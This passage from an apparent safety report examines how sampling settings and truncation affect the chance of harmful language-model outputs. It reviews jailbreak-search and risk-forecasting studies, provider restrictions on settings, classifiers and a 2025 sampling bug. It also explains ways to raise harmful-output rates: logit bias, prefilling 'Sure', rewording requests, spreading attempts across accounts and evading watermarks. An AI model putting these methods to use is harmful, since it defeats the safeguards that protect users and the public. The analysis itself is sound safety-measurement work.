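Angell and colleagues do not compare truncation settings, but their method extends to them with one change. The change is to replace P(x) with Q(x), the probability of the answer under truncation, as defined earlier. The estimate becomes

h ≈ (1/k) × Σ J(x) × Q(x)/R(x).

A harmful answer that contains a token excluded by truncation has a weight of zero. The weight of any other harmful answer is its earlier weight divided by the product of the probability masses that truncation retains at each token.

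Suppose that top-p removes one token of answer B in the example above but none of answer A, and that the retained masses along A multiply to 0.8. The weight of B becomes 0. The truncated probability of A is 0.0002/0.8 = 0.00025, so its weight is 0.00125. The new estimate is 2 × 0.00125/10 = 0.00025. Truncation has removed a third of the harmful probability, but renormalisation makes A more likely, so h falls by only a sixth.

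The proposal still meets the condition for importance sampling, since truncation only reduces the set of answers the proposal has to cover. But a tester who samples only with top-p on never sees the excluded answers and cannot estimate how likely they would be without top-p.

The tester could compare many settings using one set of answers. As in the reachability check described earlier, the tester runs the original model over each answer once and can then calculate Q for every combination of temperature and truncation. Using the same answers for every setting would also make the comparison less sensitive to chance differences between samples.

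This approach has two weaknesses. Dividing by the retained masses increases some weights much more than others, especially for long answers, so a few answers could dominate the estimate. The estimate is also zero if truncation excludes every harmful answer in the sample, even though truncation may still allow harmful answers that the proposal did not produce.

The straight-line method of Pernice and Aranguri would be harder to adapt. As the blend approaches the original model, truncation can remove a compliant token, and the rate of harmful answers that depend on that token then falls abruptly to zero. A line fitted to blends that still keep the token would predict a positive rate.

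### Rewording the request

To test how much a request's wording matters, Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, without any attempt to get around safety training. They then estimated the harm probability for each version.

Rewording a request often changed the estimated probability of harmful output by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 0.28 with the most harmful of the 25 rewordings. For Phi-4 it rose from about one in a million to 0.19, and for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.0002 to 0.45.

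Taking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect of rewording a request, but direct sampling confirmed that much of the effect was real. In a test on 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries for 11 percent of requests with the original wording and 61 percent with the rewording that had the highest estimate. The share rose from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4 and from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

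Rewording can therefore undo a protective effect of truncation. If the harm probability is one in eight million, top-p might eliminate it by removing a single rare token. A harm probability of 0.28 is much harder to eliminate. Top-p at 0.95 removes at most 5 percent of the remaining probability at each step, so it would have to cut harmful answers at seven or more steps to remove them all.

Angell and colleagues also used the reworded requests to predict the risk from new ones. If F(τ) is the share of tested requests with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

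1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if 1 percent of tested requests exceed a given level, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 new requests will too. Predictions based on 30 percent of the 7,725 reworded requests were accurate for the rest. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split can put rewordings of the same original request in both groups.

### Forecasting the worst request

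The formula above cannot predict a risk higher than the highest harm probability in the test set. A deployed model receives far more requests than any test contains, and some of them may be much more likely to lead to harm than any in the test set.

Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often inputs drawn from a known distribution would make small language models produce a rare output under greedy decoding. Importance sampling over the inputs gave better estimates than extrapolating from a distribution fitted to the model's scores. Greedy decoding is the strictest possible truncation and leaves no randomness in how the model picks words, but a rare input can still cause a rare output.

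Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the highest harm probability among a large number of requests from a much smaller test set. For each tested request with harm probability p, they calculate the score

ψ = −log(−log p).

They found that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to rarer requests.

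Suppose one request in 100 has at least a 10^−6 probability of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10^−4 probability. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of requests grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, one request in 10,000 will have a probability of at least about 0.002, and one in 100,000 at least about 0.017. A test of 1,000 requests might therefore produce no harmful answers and still indicate a serious risk at 100,000.

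Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated requests for each. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. Forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72 percent of forecasts were that close.

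The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

To save computing time, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, or of a revealing keyword within it, in most of these experiments, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. If top-p truncation removes any token of the fixed text, the text's probability is zero and its score has no finite value. If this happened for every request in a test set, there would be no trend to extrapolate, even though a differently worded request might make the text reachable again after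 release. A forecast based on the full distributions, before truncation, would still show this risk.

#### Forecasts that are too low

A follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), found that the forecast can fail on real prompts. It measured the probability that a model's response to a user prompt marked as toxic begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast for Qwen3-0.6B extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

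The mathematical analysis separates random noise, which usually makes the forecast too high, from errors that depend on the model. The forecast will tend to be too low if the highest risks grow faster than a straight line. It will also be too low if the test set lacks a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 100 million is likely to make a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion prompts after release would contain about a hundred. No method can predict the effect of such prompts if the model's behavior on common prompts carries little information about them.

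Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly use a small set of prompts to forecast the worst results in a large set, and they adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. To avoid making the model more dangerous, they let each prompt affect training only in the direction that lowers that prompt's risk. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training the model only to lower its risk reduced it by a factor of less than 6. On the toxic prompts, they used a gentler version to change the model as little as possible, and the median improvement for Qwen3-0.6B was a factor of 3.3.

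Neither paper tested truncation, but judging by the offensive-word measure, it would probably reduce the risk mainly on prompts where it was already low and do little about the few prompts that determine the worst case. If every offensive first word is very unlikely, top-p may remove them all. But top-p at 0.95 always keeps an offensive first word with a probability above 5 percent, and may make it slightly more probable.

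### Searching for a reachable harmful answer

Estimating h means adding up the probabilities of all harmful answers. Proving that harm is reachable takes only one. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* defines this as the jailbreak oracle problem. Given a model, a prompt, a judge and fixed decoding settings, it asks whether there is an answer x that the judge considers harmful and whose probability under those settings satisfies

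Q(x) ≥ ε × L(n).

Here n is the length of x in tokens, L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens of a typical response under the same settings, and the tester chooses ε. The threshold falls with length because any particular long answer is improbable.

The paper describes ε = 10^−4 as covering harmful answers that might appear once in 10,000 generations, but the definition does not imply this. If L(n) is 0.001 for a given length, the threshold is 10^−7. The threshold also applies to each answer separately, so proving that no answer exceeds it does not prove that h is small. A million harmful answers with a probability of 10^−8 each would all fall below the threshold but together make h 1 percent.

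The researchers built a program, BOA, to carry out the search. It first samples ten answers in the ordinary way. If none is harmful, it explores the tree of retained tokens, using a judge's scores to decide which branches to examine first. BOA spends up to ten minutes on each request.

They tested it on 128 harmful requests with ε = 10^−4. The table shows the share of requests for which the program found a harmful answer, and the share for which random sampling found one using the same total number of tokens.

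| Model | Temperature | Truncation | Random sampling | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.9 | Top-p 0.6 | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | Top-p 0.9 | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6 | Top-p 0.9 | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.6 | Top-p 0.9 | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.0 | Top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.6 | Top-p 0.95, top-k 20 | 14.1% | 21.1% |
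| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.7 | Top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.7 | Top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 4.7% | 7.8% |

These results address truncation more directly than the 10,000-sample experiment does, because every model ran with top-p at a known setting. Any answer that the judge correctly labeled harmful was reachable under the listed truncation. To save time, the program considered only the 512 most probable tokens at each step, so it may have missed reachable answers but could not have reported unreachable ones.

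Lowering the threshold ε uncovered more harmful answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests that yielded a harmful answer rose from 12.5 percent at ε = 1 to 24.2 percent at 10^−4 and 31.3 percent at 10^−8. Some of the answers found at the lowest threshold would be so rare that a user sampling normally might never see them.

The choice of judge raises more doubt about the exact figures. In a separate comparison on Llama 2 7B, the discovery rate ranged from 35 percent with a simple word filter to 70 percent with the researchers' chosen judge. The main results give 7.0 percent, and the paper does not explain the difference. The researchers chose this judge because it gave the highest discovery rate, but wrongly flagging more harmless answers would also raise that rate.

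#### How the settings changed the result

Top-k gave much less protection than top-p. With Llama 3.1 8B, the program found harmful answers to more than 90 percent of the requests, whether top-k kept 5, 10 or 20 of the more than 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary at each step. Top-k keeps the same number of tokens even when the model is almost certain to refuse, as the earlier refusal example showed.

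Part of the gap may come from the threshold. Top-k usually keeps more tokens than top-p when the model is confident, so typical responses have a lower probability and L(n) falls. The same ε then admits harmful answers that are less probable. The experiment does not separate this effect from the difference in reachability.

For 30 of the 128 requests, the program found no harmful answer under the default settings of Llama 3.1 8B but found one under different settings. The researchers suggest that safety training may have fitted the model too closely to those default settings. A simpler explanation is that the default top-p removed tokens that looser settings kept.

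Neither explanation can account for a harmful answer that appeared only at a stricter setting. At the same temperature, every token kept by top-p at 0.8 is also kept at 0.9, so any answer reachable at 0.8 is also reachable at 0.9. If the search succeeds only at 0.8, then at 0.9 it must have run out of time or applied a threshold too high for the answer to meet.

The program also found more harmful answers than greedy decoding did when given prompts designed to get around safety training. With search instead of greedy decoding, the success rate rose from 25.0 to 39.1 percent for one set of these prompts on Llama 3.1, and from 13.3 to 46.9 percent for another set on Qwen 3. A tester who tries only greedy decoding would count many of these prompts as failures even though they made a harmful answer reachable by search.

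In these tests, latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist deliberate disturbances to its internal activations, had a larger effect than any truncation setting. The researchers found no harmful answers from a model trained this way under its default settings, and they found harmful answers to three of the 128 requests under top-k at 5. These low numbers are encouraging, but the search was limited and may have missed other harmful answers.

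### When a search finds nothing

A successful search produces a harmful answer that anyone can check. If the program explores every path above the threshold without finding one, then no single answer above that threshold is harmful by the judge's standard. If it runs out of time first, a harmful answer above the threshold may still exist.

The program ran out of time on 69.5 percent of requests with Llama 3.1 8B and 41.4 percent with the 70-billion-parameter version. If each request ended in exactly one of the three ways, the program completed the search without finding harm for eight of the 128 requests with the smaller model and 58 with the larger one.

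The difference comes from the size of the trees. Top-p left an average of 2.33 tokens per step for the smaller model and 1.77 for the larger one. Refusals averaged 23 tokens for the smaller model and 12 for the larger. If top-p left the same number of tokens at every step, the smaller model's tree would have about 280 million paths of that length and the larger model's about 950. The program can evaluate roughly 10,000 sequences per request, so it could cover the larger model's tree but not the smaller model's.

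The researchers therefore describe the program as a tool for finding failures rather than verifying safety. The number of harmful answers it finds is a lower bound on the number the model can produce.

#### How much of the tree a search can cover

Li and colleagues' method completes the greedy response first, then repeatedly returns to the most probable branch it has not yet taken and completes that one greedily. They measure how much a partial search has established by its coverage, which is the total probability, under truncation, of the distinct responses found so far. Because the method never repeats a response, it achieves higher coverage than random sampling does with the same number of responses.

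Coverage also gives limits on harm. Let m be the coverage and b the part of it that belongs to harmful responses. Then

b ≤ h ≤ b + (1 − m),

because the unexplored responses could all be harmless or all be harmful. If a search covers 60 percent of the probability and finds harmful responses with a total of 0.1 percent, h lies between 0.1 and 40.1 percent. To show in this way that h is below one in 10,000, a search would have to cover more than 99.99 percent of the probability.

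Complete coverage is possible when truncation is strict enough. Li and colleagues used school mathematics problems to test a rule that removes every token below a fixed probability. When they set this limit high, their method could explore the whole tree with fewer than 32 responses. A limit of 0.45, for example, leaves at most two tokens at any step, and usually one. If the tree for a harmful request were this small, a tester could run the full check described earlier.

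But that check could not use all of their shortcuts. Their method abandons a branch once ten tokens in a row match an earlier response. More than 85 percent of the abandoned branches would have led to the same final answer, which is good enough for choosing the most common solution to a mathematics problem. To prove that harmful answers are unreachable, the tester would have to follow the abandoned branches too, since any of them could end differently.

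## Decoding settings in hosted services

When a model runs on a provider's servers, the provider chooses the truncation settings or decides how far callers may change them. During 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped callers from changing these settings on many of their newest models, while Google advised callers not to change the temperature. None of the three cited safety when explaining its rules to developers. Callers of the restricted models cannot make sampling more random, but the models can still produce unlikely tokens unless the provider truncates.

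### What callers can change

In early 2025, users of Anthropic's API could still choose the temperature (default 1) and top-p. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models (*Release Notes*, 2025). Users could reverse the change by setting top-p to 0.999. If they turned on extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, they could choose any top-p between 0.95 and 1.

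Newer models had stricter rules. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, accepted a temperature or a top-p value but not both, and Amazon's *Request and Response* page gives the same rule for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on AWS. For Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, the API returned an error if a request contained a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list the same restriction for Opus 4.8 in May and Sonnet 5 in June. When Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, it warned developers that code written for Haiku 4.5 could fail for this reason.

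Anthropic changed its software libraries as well. RubyDoc.info's *Class* page, which documents the Ruby library, marks top-p and top-k as deprecated and applies the restriction to models released after Opus 4.6. In August 2026, Anthropic removed all three parameters from the message functions of its Python library. Some older models still allow non-default settings, since a November 2026 release note discusses requests to Sonnet 4.6 that use them.

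At OpenAI, whether callers can set temperature and top-p depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* gives a temperature range of 0 to 2 and a default of 1, and warns that newer reasoning models may not support every parameter. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so callers cannot choose a temperature or top-p for those two models.

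Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* treats temperature as adjustable but strongly recommends keeping the default of 1.0. The guide covers models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it does not show whether later Gemini models still apply the values callers send.

| Models | What callers can choose | Defaults the provider has published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | No temperature, top-p or top-k | Temperature 1 and top-p 0.99, announced in 2025 for earlier models |
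| Anthropic: Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Temperature or top-p, but not both | The same |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No temperature or top-p | None specific to these models |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Temperature and top-p, with reasoning off | Temperature 1 |
| Google: Gemini 3 models up to 3.1 Pro | Temperature, against Google's advice | Temperature 1.0 |

### The providers' reasons

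Anthropic lowered its default top-p to improve answers and reduce errors when a model uses tools, such as a search engine. It rejects other values for Opus 4.7 and later models, but its release notes don't explain why. The news site AI Beat (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice that developers moving to Opus 4.7 leave out the sampling parameters and guide the model's behaviour through the prompt. AI Beat infers that Anthropic considers these parameters a poor means of control, but quotes no statement saying so.

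Google's explanation concerns performance. It optimised Gemini 3's reasoning for the default temperature and warns that a lower temperature may make the model repeat itself or do worse on difficult mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide lists the unsupported parameters without explanation.

A top-p setting chosen for output quality can also affect how often a model gives harmful answers. Suppose the first token of a model's response to a harmful request begins a refusal with probability 0.995 and a compliant answer with probability 0.004. At a top-p of 0.999, the refusal token alone doesn't reach the threshold, so top-p also keeps the compliant token, which then begins about 400 of every 100,000 answers. At a top-p of 0.99, the refusal token reaches the threshold alone, so top-p removes the compliant token.

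The May 2025 change would have had this effect at any step where the most probable token had probability at least 0.99 but less than 0.999. Well-trained models may often be that confident when they refuse a plainly dangerous request. The example assumes that the compliant answer can begin in only one way. Anthropic did not report whether the change affected harmful answers.

### Fixed settings with and without truncation

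A provider can stop users from changing the decoding settings without truncating anything. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1, with no other truncation, the software samples from the model's full next-token distribution, so any harmful response that safety training left possible keeps its probability. If a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harmful text, locking the settings at these values does not reduce it.

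The published figures don't show whether OpenAI's current reasoning models use truncation sampling. The GPT-6 guide gives no fixed value for temperature or top-p, and a default temperature of 1 removes no tokens. Google's recommended temperature of 1.0 doesn't show whether its models truncate either.

Anthropic explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) that it uses top-p sampling to avoid nonsensical output, typically with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999. Its 2026 release notes do not repeat these values for the models that reject a caller's settings. If those models still use 0.99, they truncate, but only mildly.

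At 0.99, top-p never removes a token with a probability above 1 percent. Most of the experiments described earlier used stricter settings. In the search experiment, for example, thresholds ranged from 0.6 to 0.95, and the program still found harmful answers from every model listed. The rates from those experiments do not apply to Claude, a different model with different training, but the results give no reason to expect a threshold of 0.99 to eliminate harmful answers where 0.8 or 0.95 did not.

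Mild truncation is most effective when a model is already nearly certain to refuse. In the earlier refusal example, the refusal token has a probability of only 0.97, so top-p at 0.99 keeps the compliant token. The model can therefore still begin a compliant response to prompts it is less certain to refuse, and those prompts produce most of the harm.

#### Truncation during hidden reasoning

The effect of truncation is more complicated in reasoning models because they produce many tokens before the visible answer. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, reasoning is always on in that model. If the same top-p applies to the reasoning, any of those tokens could change the course of the text, and a refusal no longer depends on a single high-probability first token.

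Suppose, as an invented example, that a reasoning model considers a borderline request at 20 points in its reasoning and has a 2 percent chance of moving towards compliance at each one. If it never moves back, it will have moved towards compliance in about 33 percent of samples. Top-p at 0.99 cannot remove any of those moves if each consists of one token with a probability of 2 percent. A real model may well correct itself later, but the example illustrates why a refusal that is nearly certain after the reasoning has ended may have been much less certain before.

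### What the restrictions prevent

Hosted services can prevent callers from raising the temperature or widening the retained set by not letting them change the decoding settings. In the refusal example, raising the temperature to 2 without truncation increases the chance of a compliant opening from 1.0 to 5.8 percent. Restricting the settings probably helps more against people who try many times than it does for ordinary users. Chouldechova and colleagues found this pattern.

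The restriction also prevents callers from making sampling stricter. A company that runs a chatbot on Opus 4.8 cannot choose greedy decoding or a top-p of 0.8, even if its own tests show that this would reduce harmful answers. It must rely on the provider to apply stricter truncation. AI Beat points out that many developers had set the temperature to 0 to get repeatable answers, and that requests with that setting now fail.

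Independent researchers cannot run the sweeps described earlier on a model that accepts only the default settings, because those sweeps changed one setting at a time. Researchers can still measure how often such a model gives harmful answers as its provider serves it, but they cannot find out how much of the result comes from truncation.

#### Other controls over the next token

Parameters other than temperature and truncation also affect which token comes next. OpenAI's reference page describes one called logit_bias, which lets a caller add a number between −100 and 100 to the score of any token before sampling. Adding b to a token's score multiplies its odds relative to any other token by e^b.

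A logit bias can undo truncation. In the earlier refusal example, top-p at 0.95 removes the compliant token. A bias of 5 multiplies that token's odds by about 148, which makes it more probable than the refusal token. If the software applies top-p after the bias, it keeps both tokens, and the answer begins with the compliant one about 60 percent of the time. A strict top-p therefore limits which tokens a caller can get only if the caller cannot also change the scores. OpenAI's list of parameters to remove for GPT-6 does not include logit_bias, though the company warns that support varies between models.

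Another way around truncation is prefilling, in which the caller writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Truncation applies only to tokens that the model samples, so a caller can supply "Sure" even if truncation would have excluded it, and the distribution for every later token depends on that opening. Anthropic does not support prefilling on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and it warned that prefilling Haiku 5.5 can return an error. On a model without prefilling, a caller has to persuade the model to produce the opening itself, and truncation applies to that opening.

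#### Watermarks

Changing the settings on an older model can also affect watermarking. Anthropic watermarks text from several of its models to show that it is machine-written. On 3 November 2026 it listed Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 among them, but said that text from Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the watermark if the request set temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value.

Anthropic doesn't explain why in its note. Many text watermarks slightly alter how the software picks tokens at random, so they depend on the decoding settings, and Anthropic's may be one of these. A watermark doesn't make harmful text less likely, but it may help people recognise the text afterwards as a model's output. A caller who can change Sonnet 4.6's decoding settings may be able to avoid having the text recognised.

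### What the restrictions leave open

Callers still control the prompt. Angell and colleagues found that an ordinary rewording of a request can raise its harm probability by several orders of magnitude. No temperature change in the experiments described earlier had as large an effect on a single request. A caller can also write a long conversation before the request or, through an API, supply instructions that the model treats as coming from a developer. Each of these changes the next-token distributions to which the provider's fixed truncation applies.

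Callers can also repeat a request. According to OpenAI's reference page, a single request can return up to 128 answers on models that support the option, so 79 requests would be enough to collect 10,000 answers. OpenAI charges for the tokens in every answer, which is some deterrent.

Providers can limit repeated requests without changing decoding settings. They cap each customer's usage per minute, although Anthropic raised its caps in June 2026, and they can suspend accounts. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a business identify which of its customers sent each request, so that Anthropic can restrict one person without cutting off the whole business. OpenAI asks developers for a similar identifier to help it detect people who violate its policies.

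Such limits reduce N, the number of tries, but do not change the harm probability h. With h = 0.0001, a person needs about 6,900 tries for an even chance of at least one harmful answer. If the provider suspends the account after 50 tries, the chance is 0.5 percent. Suspending accounts does little to reduce the total number of harmful answers across all customers, because most of them make few attempts. It also requires the provider to recognise the attempts, which is harder if a person spreads them over many accounts or words each one differently.

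### Classifiers on requests and answers

Many hosted services check text with classifiers, which are separate programs that estimate whether a request or an answer is harmful. Claude Fable 5 runs safety classifiers on the request and again while the model is writing. If one flags the text, the API stops and reports a refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 has classifiers for both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's reference page describes an option that checks input and output separately and either reports a score or blocks the text.

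A classifier blocks text based on its content, while truncation removes tokens based on their probability, so the two methods catch very different outputs. Top-p will never remove a harmful answer made up of the most probable tokens, but a classifier can block it. Truncation may make a rare harmful answer unreachable even if its wording would have gotten past the classifier.

If a classifier misses a share m of the harmful answers to a prompt, the probability that a harmful answer reaches the caller is

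h × m.

If the model generates a harmful answer with probability h = 0.001 and the classifier misses it with probability m = 0.05, a harmful answer gets through with probability hm = 0.00005, or once in 20,000 answers. Over 10,000 independent tries, the chance of at least one harmful answer getting through is about 39 percent. Without the classifier, it would be almost certain. Truncation that halves h also halves hm, provided that m stays the same, and truncation that makes h exactly zero makes hm zero however poor the classifier is.

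Truncation might change the share of harmful answers that an output classifier detects, because it changes the mixture of those answers as well as their total probability. The remaining ones may be easier or harder to detect. A classifier that checks the request receives the same text on every try, so it will usually block all the tries or none of them, and repeating the request does little to help the caller get past it.

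Researchers therefore cannot compare hosted services with bare models by their decoding settings alone. If a hosted model gives few harmful answers, the cause may be safety training, a classifier or truncation, and the error codes show only some of the classifier's interventions. Developers can also have a refused request run again on a different model, an option that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5. The answer then comes from the second model's next-token distributions, which have their own set of reachable responses.

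### What outsiders can check

A tester can find out with a single request whether a service rejects a parameter, but finding the value that the provider uses instead is harder. For models that reject only non-default values, the tester could send several values of top-p and see which ones the service accepts. An accepted value would suggest the default but not prove it, because software sometimes accepts a value for compatibility and then ignores it.

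Token probabilities would give a better check, but developers now have less access to them. OpenAI's reference page lists an option to return the log probability of each token in an answer. Under the GPT-6 guide, developers must also remove this option unless reasoning is off, so it is unavailable on GPT-6 Astra. Where the option works, it covers only the tokens in the model's own output. The reachability check described earlier requires running the exact text of a harmful answer the tester already has through the model to get its token probabilities.

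#### Inferring the settings from outputs

In 2023 Ippolito and colleagues showed that an outsider can sometimes infer from a system's output alone whether it uses top-k or top-p sampling. They tested their methods on open models and on hosted systems such as ChatGPT.

The truncation setting is easy to detect if the model's own probabilities are known. Suppose 100 tokens each have a 1 percent probability after a certain prompt. Top-k at 40 will produce at most 40 of them, top-p at 0.9 will produce 90, and sampling without truncation will eventually produce all 100. After 1,000 answers, a token that is still available has only about a 0.004 percent chance of not having appeared, so the number of different tokens reveals the setting quite precisely. Even top-p at 0.99 would be detectable, because one of the 100 tokens would never appear.

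However, outsiders rarely know a hosted model's probabilities, and a model asked to choose a word at random usually picks some words more often than others. Even without truncation, a word with a probability of 0.01 percent will be missing from 1,000 answers about 90 percent of the time. A word may therefore be missing because the provider removed it or because it was rare. The test works best for strict settings, such as a small k, which leave an obvious gap, and worst for mild ones, such as a top-p of 0.99 or 0.999.

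Hidden reasoning makes it even harder to infer decoding settings from a model's answers. When a model reasons first, each answer follows a different text, which users may not be able to see. Anthropic, for example, does not return Fable 5's raw reasoning. The visible answers then come from a mixture of many next-token distributions, each truncated separately. Top-p may remove a word after one line of reasoning and keep it after another, so the number of different words in the answers no longer corresponds to the size of any retained set.

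To establish that a harmful answer is unreachable, a tester would need to know both the decoding setting and the probability of every token in that answer at the step where it would be generated. Without those probabilities, the tester can only sample, and a sample with no harmful answers gives only the upper limits on h calculated earlier.

### A truncation fault at Anthropic

The arguments so far depend on the software truncating correctly, which Anthropic's did not always do in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's postmortem describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse between August and early September, one of which involved the code that finds the most probable tokens.

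To apply top-p, the software has to rank tokens by probability. Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of hardware, including Google's TPU chips, where a single model is split across many chips that must exchange data to produce the ranking. In December 2024 the company discovered that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens highest, and the most probable token could be dropped as a result. Engineers added a workaround.

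On 26 August 2025 Anthropic deployed a rewrite of its sampling code that was meant to fix the underlying problem, and removed the workaround. This exposed a different fault in a fast, approximate version of top-k. The approximation was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, where they would hardly matter. Under some conditions it returned completely wrong results and could again drop the most probable token. The fault was hard to reproduce because it appeared or disappeared with unrelated changes, such as whether debugging tools were on.

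Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported similar problems. It also suspected that the fault affected some requests to Sonnet 4, but could not reproduce it there. The company then switched to an exact version of top-k and accepted a small loss of speed.

#### What a missing top token would do to a refusal

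All three truncation methods are supposed to keep the most probable token. Much of their value for safety depends on this, because for an ordinary harmful request that token usually begins a refusal. If the software wrongly drops the refusal token in the refusal example, the remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.03, and renormalisation raises the chance of a compliant opening from 1 percent to 33 percent. At a temperature of zero, the software picks the most probable remaining token, so the compliant opening becomes certain.

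This calculation uses an invented example. Anthropic reported that the fault caused poor answers but did not report harmful ones, and it gave no figure for how many answers were affected. The model might also recover, since a reply that opens with the wrong word can still turn into a refusal. Anthropic believes its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes.

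Another of the three faults, a misconfiguration on the TPU servers, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so a few people who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Top-p is meant to remove such tokens, but it relies on the probabilities it receives, so it did not filter out tokens with wrongly high probabilities. This fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

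Anthropic's usual pre-release checks, which include safety evaluations and tests of ability, did not reveal the problems users were reporting. The company has since promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the systems that serve customers. Outsiders who test a hosted model face a similar difficulty, because their results may hold only for the hardware and software that handled their requests. Neither the top-k fault nor the misconfiguration affected Claude on other companies' platforms. Anthropic warned that the repair, which uses exact top-k, might slightly affect truncation by changing which tokens near the top-p threshold are included.

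## Open-weight models and decoding set by the user

A developer that publishes a model's weights can recommend decoding settings but cannot enforce them. The recommended settings usually come in a small file, generation_config.json, which people download with the weights. The program that runs the model may use these settings, ignore them or supply its own values for any that are missing, and the user can override any of these values.

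Researchers who test open models often start from the developers' settings and report them. The table lists the truncation values that Howard and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* reported for some of these models.

| Model | Top-k | Top-p |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 64 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B and 8B | none listed | 0.95 |
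| Llama-3.1-8B | none listed | 0.9 |

None of the reported settings includes min-p. The DeepSeek and Llama models combine top-p with a temperature of 0.6.

Some of these values may not have been chosen carefully. Programmers working on llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, discussed whether to adopt model developers' recommendations, and one of them said that some were probably copied from elsewhere.

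### What the software does when the user sets nothing

A change to llama.cpp by Teo (2025) lets a model file carry its own recommended settings. Since November 2025, llama.cpp has used the user's value for each setting if there is one, otherwise the value in the model file, and otherwise its built-in default. The tool that converts a model to GGUF, llama.cpp's file format, copies the values from generation_config.json, and whoever does the conversion can replace them.

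The program's built-in defaults matter because a model's recommendations rarely cover every setting. In Teo's test, a small DeepSeek model came with only one recommended setting, a temperature of 0.6. The program applied that temperature and added its own defaults of 40 for top-k, 0.95 for top-p and 0.05 for min-p.

Other programs treat a missing value differently. ORippler, who reviewed Teo's change, pointed out that Hugging Face's transformers library turns off every sampling rule that the developer's file leaves out, except top-k. He said that vLLM, a program for serving a model to many users at once, also leaves unspecified rules off. He thought llama.cpp should do the same, but acknowledged that the change would disrupt existing users.

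The difference can determine whether a model can begin a harmful answer. Suppose a developer recommends only top-p at 0.95, and a model's first token begins a refusal with probability 0.80, an ambiguous reply with 0.11 and a compliant answer with 0.03, with the rest spread over rarer tokens. Top-p keeps the compliant token because the two more likely tokens total only 0.91. In llama.cpp, the default min-p of 0.05 then removes it, since 0.03 is below the threshold of 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. vLLM keeps the compliant token, which begins about 3 percent of answers.

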